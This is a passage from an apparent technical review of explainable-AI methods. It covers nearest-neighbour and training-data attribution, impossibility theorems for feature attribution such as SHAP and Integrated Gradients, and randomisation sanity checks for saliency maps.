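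Distance in b is like distance in a hidden layer that keeps only what the model uses. Real hidden layers often keep more. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a representation can contain information the model does not use for its prediction. If the hidden layer in the example still carried a, but the final step gave it zero weight, A could again be the nearest neighbour by hidden-layer distance. *NObSP* (2026) instead takes the cosine between two lists of contributions to the predicted class, so anything that contributes nothing to the class score adds nothing to the similarity.

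Even when the distance uses only b, the nearest case can be on the other side of the threshold. For the input (10, 0.52), A is 0.12 away and B is 0.18 away, so the program shows A, although the model predicts 1 for the input and 0 for A. Poché and colleagues call it a major issue that methods do not always check whether the neighbour gets the same prediction.

They also warn that the user may not know why the model treats two cases as similar. If both objects are red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) gives examples from photographs of clothing. The task was to find images that were similar for the same reason as a given pair. Searching by cosine similarity alone often matched overall appearance instead, returning plain shirts when the given pair had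 stripes in common.

One response is to compare explanations instead of inputs. Poché and colleagues describe a method that computes a saliency map for every stored case and selects the cases whose maps are closest to the input's map. These neighbours share the model's apparent reasons, but only if the saliency maps are faithful to the model.

Another recent metric compares which units inside the network are switched on. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, define it as

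similarity = 1 − (number of hidden units in different on/off states) ÷ (number of hidden units)

If 20 of 100 units are on for one input but off for the other, the two inputs have a similarity of 0.8. This metric makes sense for ReLU networks because two inputs that switch on exactly the same units pass through the same linear formula. But that formula can still give them different outputs, and the metric weights every unit equally, regardless of how much it affects the output.

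Hidden-layer distance and shared activation patterns do not show that a stored case helped cause the output. The case may not even have been in the training data, and if it was, the model might have given the same answer without it. Madsen and colleagues provide a search with their language model, Steerling-8B, that finds training text whose representation resembles that of the model's output, but they say that this shows similarity, not causation. Kim and colleagues used activation similarity, together with a second ranking, only to choose which training labels to flip. Their causal evidence comes from then retraining the network to see whether its prediction changed.

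### Consistency

The second claim, that the model treats the neighbour like the input, can be tested without retraining. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. If e(x) is the neighbour shown for x, and w is another input drawn at random from those that arise in practice, then

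consistency at x = P( f(w) = f(x) | e(w) = e(x) )

The consistency of the whole system is the average over all inputs. Suppose a program shows the same stored photograph for ten inputs, and the classifier labels nine "hummingbird" and one "bee". Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator compares each input with the other nine. Each input labelled "hummingbird" shares its label with eight of the others, and the input labelled "bee" shares its label with none, so the average is 0.8.

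The two metrics in the earlier example differ greatly in consistency. Suppose b is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the value of a. With raw distance, the nearest neighbour is A when a is above about 6 and B otherwise, almost regardless of b. Half of the inputs that receive each neighbour therefore get the answer 1 and half get 0, so consistency is about 0.5, which is chance level. With distance in b alone, the nearest neighbour is B when b is above 0.55 and A otherwise. All the inputs that receive B get the answer 1, and ten in eleven of those that receive A get 0, so consistency rises to about 0.91.

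These scores depend on the data. If b were above 0.5 for every input, the model would always answer 1 and both metrics would be perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues split a set of income records into two populations and found that a different explanation method was the most consistent in each. They advise against using an explanation method on a new population without checking it there.

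The estimator also needs the same neighbour to appear more than once. With a million stored photographs and a few thousand test inputs, most neighbours would appear only once, and the estimator counts each as zero. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a system with a consistency of 1 from one with 0.5. They suggest grouping similar explanations, which could mean using a smaller set of stored cases when the explanations are neighbours.

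Uninformative explanations can also easily have high consistency. If a program picked a random stored photograph from the predicted class as the neighbour, any two inputs with the same neighbour would have the same prediction. Consistency would be 1, but the user would learn nothing from the photograph beyond the label.

### Neighbours from the predicted class only

Many programs search only the predicted class and show the closest case in it, rather than a random one. The user therefore can't see how close the nearest cases in other classes were. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph that a classifier wrongly labelled "Caspian Tern". The nearest Caspian terns look very much like the bird in the photograph, but they would also look like it if the label were right, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the label. To judge the label, a user would also need to see the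 closest birds of other species.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore take one neighbour from each of the most probable classes. On a set of 200 bird species, one of their classifiers had the right species among its top ten 98.63% of the time, so ten such neighbours would nearly always include one of the right species. They trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species, and used its judgements of these neighbours to re-rank the classifier's labels. This raised the accuracy of their most accurate bird classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%. The neighbours from the less probable classes helped correct some of the classifier's mistakes, and people who saw them accepted fewer wrong labels.

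A program can also search all classes at once and show which classes the neighbours belong to. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) does this for a network that sorts heartbeats into four types, finding neighbours by their distance in a hidden layer. A doctor can then see when the neighbours are split between two types, which a single label would not show. Only 0.8% of the heartbeats were of the rarest type, though, so a shortage of neighbours of that type may partly reflect its rarity in the data.

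### Matching a language model's output to its training text

A language model's training data can contain trillions of tokens, which makes influence functions very expensive to compute. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, use exact text matching instead. Their tool works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public, and it processes a response in five steps:

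1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches made up of the least common tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches into one highlight, and merges extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

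For the largest OLMo model at the time, the tool searched 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It took about 4.5 seconds per response, because a sorted index lets it look up a phrase without reading the whole collection. One OLMo response included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the same words in training documents and linked to the original web page.

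OLMoTrace is closest to a raw-input metric. It doesn't use the model's weights, and it would return the same documents if a person had typed the response. Because it searches only training data, a match could have influenced the model, but the match doesn't show that it did. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. But they also justify the method with the rule of thumb that training text with overlapping wording is likely to be influential.

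Exact matching can also mislead about the text itself. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that merging overlapping matches can highlight a passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match and the remaining fragments occurred in many other files.

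Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much text matching and influence differ. They asked a model with 8 billion parameters to complete factual statements, then searched its 365 million training passages with BM25, which matches text, and with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they gave the trained model one more training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

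This second test favours gradient methods because a training step follows the gradient. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage again, rather than its effect during the original training. Still, not every gradient method does well on it. Multiplying the gradients without correcting for their magnitude gave a gain of only 0.04 points, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and so ranked highest.

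Some of the passages that TrackStar ranked highly supported an answer without stating it. For example, when the model had to name a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other highly ranked passages only shared a name with the question or repeated the answer many times. With larger models and longer training, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, but there was still a gap between the passages it ranked highly and those that stated the fact.

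## Proofs about what attribution scores can reveal

People often use attribution scores to predict what a model would do with a slightly different input. A loan applicant who sees a negative score for income wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer who sees a high score for a watermark wants to know whether changing it would change the label. Completeness and linearity do not by themselves make the scores reliable for this purpose, though they may seem to. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that a method with both properties, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at such questions unless the user knows something more about the model.

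### Reading a score as a statistical test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user starts with a claim about how the model behaves near the input, such as "raising this feature slightly raises the output", then looks at the scores and accepts or rejects the claim. Two numbers describe how good the user's rule for doing this is:

sensitivity = the lowest probability of accepting the claim, over all models for which it is true

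specificity = the lowest probability of rejecting the claim, over all models for which it is false

Both definitions use the lowest probability because the user doesn't know which of the possible models they are dealing with, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. Someone who ignores the scores and accepts the claim 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two numbers always add up to 1 for a guesser, and they add up to 2 for a perfect test. The theorem is that, for any rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method,

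sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way far from it, which neural networks easily are. It also assumes that the baseline has some chance of lying outside the neighbourhood the claim is about. For example, a black baseline always lies outside it when the question is about slightly darkening a bright pixel.

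### Why the scores can't settle the question

The proof needs only a narrow form of linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score must equal the score that its own function would get alone. For a model f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), completeness then fixes every score:

scoreᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of fᵢ over the baseline)

The formula uses the values of fᵢ at the input and at the baseline. It doesn't contain the slope at the input or any other information about what happens when xᵢ changes a little.

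Suppose the user's claim is true of one such model and false of another. Without changing either model near the input, we can raise or lower their outputs far away until the baseline averages give both models the same scores. Linearity lets us do this one feature at a time, because adjusting one function doesn't change the scores of the others. The user then receives identical scores from both models and accepts the claim with the same probability, p, in both cases. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p.

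A one-feature example, based on a result in the same paper, shows how this misleads people. The model is f(x) = x² − x, the input is x = 1, and the baseline is equally likely to be √0.6 or −√0.6 (about ±0.77). The second model in the table, h, is a straight line that gets the same score.

| | f(x) = x² − x | h(x) = 0.6 − 0.6x |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output over the baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 |
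| Score for x | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Slope at x = 1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

A user who wants a higher output might take the negative score to mean that x is too high, and lower it. That works for h, but it reduces the output of f, which is −0.09 at x = 0.9. The score is still calculated correctly, because the output of f at x = 1 is 0.6 below the baseline average, mostly because f is about 1.37 at the negative baseline point. But the score measures the difference from the baseline average, and the user wanted to know how changing x would affect the output.

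*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no complete method can also be purely local, which means giving a score of zero to any feature that makes no difference near the input. Its example is a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If x₁ is well above zero at the input and well below zero at the baseline, small changes to the input have no effect, so a purely local method gives every feature a score of zero. But completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. Dropping the baseline from the definition of completeness doesn't help, because a model that always outputs 7 would then need scores that add up to 7, although no feature affects its output.

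The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack either property, including raw gradients. It also doesn't cover *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models that scores a model's internal parts relative to one another. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the total can't be tied to a change in output. This exemption is not evidence that the method's scores predict behaviour.

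### What happened with trained networks

An obvious objection is that the proof relies on the worst model in a large class, one built specifically to defeat the test. Training might never produce anything like it. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that trained models may have more structure than their assumptions require, and they ran experiments to see whether the extra structure helps.

The experiments, which also appear in the 2022 preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, covered five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. The researchers used attribution scores to answer two kinds of question. The first was whether to raise or lower a feature for recourse, which means changing one's own input to get a better decision. The second was whether a model relied on a spurious feature.

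SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the two complete and linear methods, were close to chance almost throughout, so whatever structure these networks had wasn't enough to make those methods reliable. Simple local methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images, which suggests that switching to gradients doesn't solve the problem. Still, eight datasets can't show that every trained model behaves this way, and a different training procedure could produce networks whose scores are easier to interpret.

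### Where there are guarantees

The same work contains positive results, and they are useful in practice. The first concerns linear models. If a user knows that the model is linear, with weight wᵢ on feature i, a complete and linear method gives

scoreᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average baseline value of feature i)

and dividing by the difference in brackets recovers the weight exactly, as long as that difference isn't zero. The sign of the score alone can still mislead. If the weight is 2, the baseline average is 5 and the input value is 3, the score is −4, although raising the feature would raise the output.

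Even a correctly recovered weight describes only the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many attribution methods give scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help the model cancel noise. For example, suppose one sensor records temperature plus electrical interference and another records only the interference. The best linear model for temperature subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a weight of −1 even though its reading alone gives no information about temperature. The paper treats such scores as a fault in the methods. They are correct by the definition of faithfulness used here, since the model does use the second sensor, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that interference predicts temperature.

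Gradients have a guarantee for very small changes. If the slope is positive, a small enough increase in the feature raises the output, however complicated the model is. How small is small enough depends on how quickly the slope itself can change. If the slope never changes by more than β for each unit that the feature moves, the gradient gives the right direction for every step shorter than

2 × |slope| ÷ β

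For f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, the slope is 1 and β is 2, so the limit is a step of 1. This limit is exact, because lowering x by less than 1 lowers the output and lowering it by more than 1 raises it. Without a value for β, a user doesn't know the limit.

Saturation can also make the gradient a very poor measure of how a large change in the input affects the output. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) has a slope of only about 0.03 at x = 1, but setting x to zero removes the entire output of 0.99.

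The most dependable option is to query the model directly instead of relying on attribution. If an applicant wants to know whether an extra £5,000 of income would change the decision, running the model once more with the higher income gives the answer. Broader claims require more queries because they involve searching the neighbourhood for a behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction p of the neighbourhood, n random queries find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

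Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features in which they say about 20,000 evaluations achieve a sensitivity of over 90%, but their formula gives about 88% for 20,000 and requires about 22,000 to reach 90%. So many are needed because a region that spans 40% of the neighbourhood's width in each of ten features fills only 0.4¹⁰ of its volume, about one part in 10,000. With twenty features, the same 40% would require about 210 million evaluations. For a small tabular model, 22,000 evaluations might take seconds, but random search is infeasible for a photograph with thousands of pixels unless the user narrows the question.

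Methods that query a model only by switching features on and off face another limit. *The Query Channel* (2026) applies information theory to the masked copies of an input that LIME and KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, send to a model. If an explanation at the required level of detail takes more information than these queries can carry, no method can reliably recover it from the model's answers, even when a short and valid explanation exists.

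### Every method has its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why methods with different guarantees give different answers. They show that eight popular methods all fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they generate that neighbourhood and how they measure the fit. Integrated Gradients uses the path from the baseline to the input. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion use copies of the input with features switched off, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, uses noisy copies of the input. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM fall outside this scheme.

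Under the "no free lunch" theorem for explanations, however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the complex model and the best simple one. No explanation is therefore best unless a neighbourhood is specified. For a linear model that distance is zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that fits everywhere.

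Han and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard for choosing a method, that the explanation should recover the model when the model is as simple as the explanation. On a linear model with continuous inputs, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME that adds continuous noise) return the weights. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the input value. The researchers confirmed this on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. For continuous data, they recommend the first three methods, or modified versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. For features that are themselves binary, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

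On/off methods can also miss a feature's effect completely. Suppose f(x) = sin(x), the input is x = π, and "off" means setting x to zero. The output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all give the feature a score of zero. Yet the slope at π is −1, so a small change in either direction changes the output.

In a further experiment, Han and colleagues used a neural network trained on the same life-expectancy data. They altered the features each method had ranked least important and measured how much the prediction moved, with less movement counting as better. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the on/off methods did best. When they added random noise, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. In both cases, the best methods were those that used the same type of change as the test, so a ranking of attribution methods means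 little unless readers know how the inputs were altered.

### Advice that works and advice that stays steady

Researchers often want explanations to be robust, meaning that almost identical inputs should get almost identical scores. This seems fair to, for example, two loan applicants with nearly the same finances. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that robustness conflicts with giving useful advice. Their result covers every attribution method, including those that are neither complete nor linear.

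An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a change within the user's reach would give a sufficient improvement, its scores, read as a direction in which to change the features, point towards such a change. The requirement is lenient because any workable direction will do and the length of the step doesn't matter. Even so, there is a proof that for some continuous models, no method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

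The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 1.25. Users above about 0.225 have to increase x, and users below about −0.225 have to decrease it. In between, either direction works. The score must therefore be negative on the left and positive on the right. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a user at that point gets no direction even though both would work.

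Van Erven's failed attempts to submit an acceptable photograph for a Dutch railway card inspired a more practical example. The model accepts a portrait only if it has enough contrast, measured as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and the background. For one rejected portrait, darkening the background would have helped, but LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat maps. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Using those scores to edit the photograph would brighten the person and the background equally, leaving the contrast unchanged.

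Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness rather than recourse, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation. They suggest presenting several possible directions, which would remove the difficulty in the x² example. Simple models can also avoid the conflict. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, one with no dents or gaps, then pointing each rejected user to the nearest accepted input gives advice that is both useful and robust. The researchers doubt that the remaining cases can be dismissed as rare, because a model can have many points where the advice changes abruptly, and a large share of users may be close to one.

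### How simple a model has to be

The reply that real models have more structure raises the question of how much structure is enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) address this question for several types of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of models the user considers possible and keep only those that give the observed output for the input. Then they keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They count the explanation as informative if this last step makes the set less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

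Some explanations pass common tests of faithfulness but fail this standard. For example, an explanation that only repeats the model's output depends entirely on the model and is never wrong, but it doesn't eliminate any candidates.

Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have any slope at the input and still do anything elsewhere. They are also uninformative if the model is known to stay close to a straight line but can have tiny, steep ripples, since the gradient may reflect only a ripple. They become informative when there are known limits on both the slopes and how fast the slopes change. The same kind of condition gave the gradient a usable range in the x² − x example.

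SHAP scores depend on much more of the model than a gradient does, but with ten features they give only ten equations for 1,023 unknown averages. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not of unlimited depth. It is uninformative even for sums of one-feature functions when each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree. For these sums, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, as the formula given earlier implies, but a contribution at one input does not constrain the function at other inputs.

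When features are correlated, SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the real data. Changing the model's outputs for those combinations can change the scores without changing any prediction a user would receive.

Günther and colleagues argue that it is fair to ask what a local explanation reveals about the rest of the model, even if the explanation is only meant to justify one decision. They argue that all the practical methods compute their scores by examining the model at other inputs or in a small neighbourhood, and that nobody can formally judge an explanation method by treating each explanation in isolation. Their argument is convincing for anyone who wants to act on the scores, because acting on them means submitting a different input.

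They also identify ways to make explanations informative for complicated models. A developer could certify that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. For models with bounded slopes, the gradient and the certificate together are informative even where the gradient alone is not. This still wouldn't guarantee recourse. For f(x) = x² at zero, the gradient is zero and changes slowly, so a certificate would correctly show that the function is almost flat nearby, but the user still wouldn't know which way to change the input.

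The argument from structure is therefore partly right. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can be accurate and have low curvature, so a model need not be trivial for its gradients to be informative. But they use "informative" to mean only that the gradients reduce the complexity of the set of possible models by some amount, and they leave open how smooth a model must be before its gradients are useful in practice. The user also has to know that the model is smooth, which the scores don't show. Unless developers provide assurances of smoothness, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current local explanations being appropriate for auditing, or for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act.

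*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) extends the impossibility results to other goals. It proves that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance by the AI system in it, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness. It recommends giving up complete faithfulness in most applications. This loss is modest because the proof does not limit how close an explanation can come to complete faithfulness.

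*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) deals with explanations that present part of the input as enough to determine the label. Such a part may not exist. If one molecule is contained whole within another with a different label, every fragment of the first also occurs in the second, so no fragment can guarantee the first molecule's label. The paper identifies a molecule with this problem in MUTAG, a standard dataset for predicting whether chemicals cause mutations.

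*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features that are strongly correlated, such as a person's height and arm length. Training the same kind of model twice can produce two equally accurate models, one relying more on height and the other more on arm length. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. Avoiding this conflict requires leaving the two features unranked. The paper proves this in four lines and checks the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

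## Randomisation tests: does the explanation change when the model does?

The proofs in the previous section limit what certain scores can reveal about a model. Experiments can test the more basic question of whether the scores depend on the trained model at all. Researchers don't need to know the model's reasons to do this. They deliberately damage a network, run the explanation method again on the same photograph, and compare the new heatmap with the old one. If the two match, the method produces the same heatmap even when the network has learned nothing. In the best-known experiments of this kind, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised the trained weights in one test and the training labels in another.

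### Random weights and shuffled labels

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a weight test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages, with a new map produced after each, and by the last stage none of what the network had learned remained. A variant that randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged gave similar results.

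For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that an image's label no longer had anything to do with its contents. They then trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorising individual images, and on new images it did no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST). They give the example of CT scans. If someone assigned the diagnoses at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have shown how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

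Comparing two maps requires a measure of similarity, and they used four:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which compares the order of the pixels from most negative to most positive
- the rank correlation of the scores without their signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two maps by average, contrast and pattern
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of the edges in each part of a map

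Each of the four measures gives 1 for identical maps. To get a baseline for low values, the team compared real maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

### Which maps changed

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even with every layer randomised. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with random weights, so a radiologist could not have used the map to check what the network had learned.

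The label test gave a less clear-cut result. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into separate patches. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone glancing at one could easily have found it plausible.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector traces the outline of a bird in a photograph, and a person who expects the classifier to rely on the bird could mistake that outline for an explanation.

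The structure of image classifiers partly explains the resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a patch of clear sky, the same ones are on around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the same may happen in networks with many such layers.

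### Why multiplying by the input preserves the outline

The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the shape of the bird after several stages of randomisation, and the three measures that reflect this (SSIM, HOG and rank correlation without signs) stayed fairly high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Although the maps looked much the same, they no longer showed correctly which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. Users can't see this change if a program draws only the size of each score.

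Because both methods multiply by the input, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, like the crow's feathers earlier. The background of an MNIST image is entirely black, so the digit stands out in every map, whatever the slopes. If one pixel in five is ink, all equally bright, and two networks have unrelated slopes with random signs, the rank correlation between their maps is about 0.98 when signs are ignored and 0 when they are kept. For the slopes alone, it would be 0 either way. All of the similarity comes from the image, which is the same for both networks. The effect is weaker in photographs, where few pixels are exactly zero, but dark areas still tend to get small scores.

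Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. On Inception, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the maps with it.

With text, by contrast, both versions of Integrated Gradients changed when the team randomised the weights of BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained further to tell positive from negative sentences. The typical similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. Each token enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up their scores. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel, and the list, unlike a photograph, has no outline to preserve. So a method that fails the test on photographs may pass it on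 text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compute explanations with and without the multiplication to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

### The same test for nearest neighbours

Hanawa and colleagues applied the weight test to nearest-neighbour explanations and added two tests of plausibility. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on six datasets (two each of images, text and tables) and repeated each test ten times on samples of 500 inputs.

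The randomisation test uses a relevance metric to rank all the training cases by their relevance to an input, once with the trained model and once with a model that has random weights. A rank correlation of 1 means that the ranking is the same for both models, and the metric passes if the correlation is near 0.

The identical-class test checks whether the top-ranked case belongs to the class the model predicted. If a program supports the label "cat" with a photograph of a dog, users may conclude that the model is broken and ignore even its correct predictions.

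The identical-subclass test is stricter. The researchers merged the original classes at random into two new ones, so that no metric would benefit from suiting a particular grouping. They then trained a model to tell the new classes apart and checked whether the top-ranked case came from the same original class as the input. A model might group cats and frogs together as animals, but a frog would still be an odd explanation for why it classified a cat as an animal.

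These are the results for five of the 14 metrics, with success rates averaged over all datasets and models:

| Relevance metric | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Fails | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance across all hidden layers | Fails | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Influence functions | Passes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
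| Gradient cosine | Passes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Raw-input distance must fail the randomisation test because it never uses the model. But on MNIST, it found a neighbour of the predicted class for 93% of inputs to a neural network. Two handwritten 3s have similar pixels, so the neighbours look convincing whatever the model does. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was only 26%.

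Distance across all hidden layers also gives plausible neighbours, but how much it depends on the model varies between datasets. For a small network, the rank correlation was 0.13 on CIFAR-10 but 0.79 on MNIST, so Hanawa and colleagues judged that it failed the test. The line between passing and failing is partly a matter of judgement, since distance in the last hidden layer passed even though its correlation reached 0.62 on one of the tables.

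Influence functions, by contrast, clearly depend on the model, since their rankings before and after randomisation had almost nothing in common. But for the small network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the top-ranked case belonged to the predicted class only 10% of the time, the same as picking a case at random. The cause was the outliers with large gradients described earlier. A version that ignores gradient size raised the average class score from 0.372 to 0.779. The low score shows that users would find the neighbours unconvincing, not that influence functions are unfaithful, since a photograph of a dog may have affected how the model classifies a cat.

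Gradient cosine did best overall, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. However, its near-perfect class score is due in large part to its formula, which includes the labels. In logistic regression, the metric is the product of two cosines, one between the inputs and one between the model's errors (its predicted probabilities minus the label). The error is negative for the label's own class and positive for all the others, so the cosine between errors is never negative for two cases with the same label but can be for two cases with different labels. This favours cases with the predicted label whether or not their inputs are similar, so a score of 0.996 is weak evidence that the neighbours reflect the model's reasons.

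Gradient cosine's pass on the randomisation test can mislead in a similar way. As an earlier section explained, in two-class logistic regression it depends on the model's weights only through the predicted label. If the trained and random models each use their own predicted label for an input, the two rankings are identical when the labels agree, giving a correlation of 1, and exactly reversed when they disagree, giving −1. If the models agree on half the inputs, the average correlation is 0, which counts as a perfect pass even though the metric uses only the model's predicted label.

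### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues blamed the methods for a result that the images may have caused. An MNIST digit is the only object in its image. An untrained network may respond to the digit's strokes, and a trained network should too, so a faithful method could produce the same map for both. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the centre, which could have a similar effect.

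They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that an untrained one would not single out. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. Even on a complete digit, its Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from an untrained network's. For another, they added shapes to the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Each network's map highlighted the object it was trained to identify.

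Other tests used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one of the two determined the label. Maps for an untrained network, and for one that had not yet learned this task, marked both photographs. After the network was trained on the pairs, the map marked only the espresso. Ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed these tests.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But the evidence consists of a few purpose-built tasks and example images, and it doesn't show that the method is informative for ordinary photographs. If trained and random networks give the same map for a photograph, a user can't tell from the map which network produced it, even if the photograph is the reason the maps match. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both methods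 pass when the tasks are suitable.

The result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods on three networks that locate and name the objects in a photograph. It used a visual checklist to score how much the maps changed, using 15 images. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, but with the older Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and Integrated Gradients 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation's special rule for them never applies and the method behaves like an ordinary gradient.

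### Noise and the order of the layers

Other critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model but object to how the tests measure this. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reported that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly in randomisation tests, clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in blurring tests. These tests blur the highest-scoring parts of a photograph and measure how far the model's output falls. They attributed the conflicting results to two features of the randomisation test.

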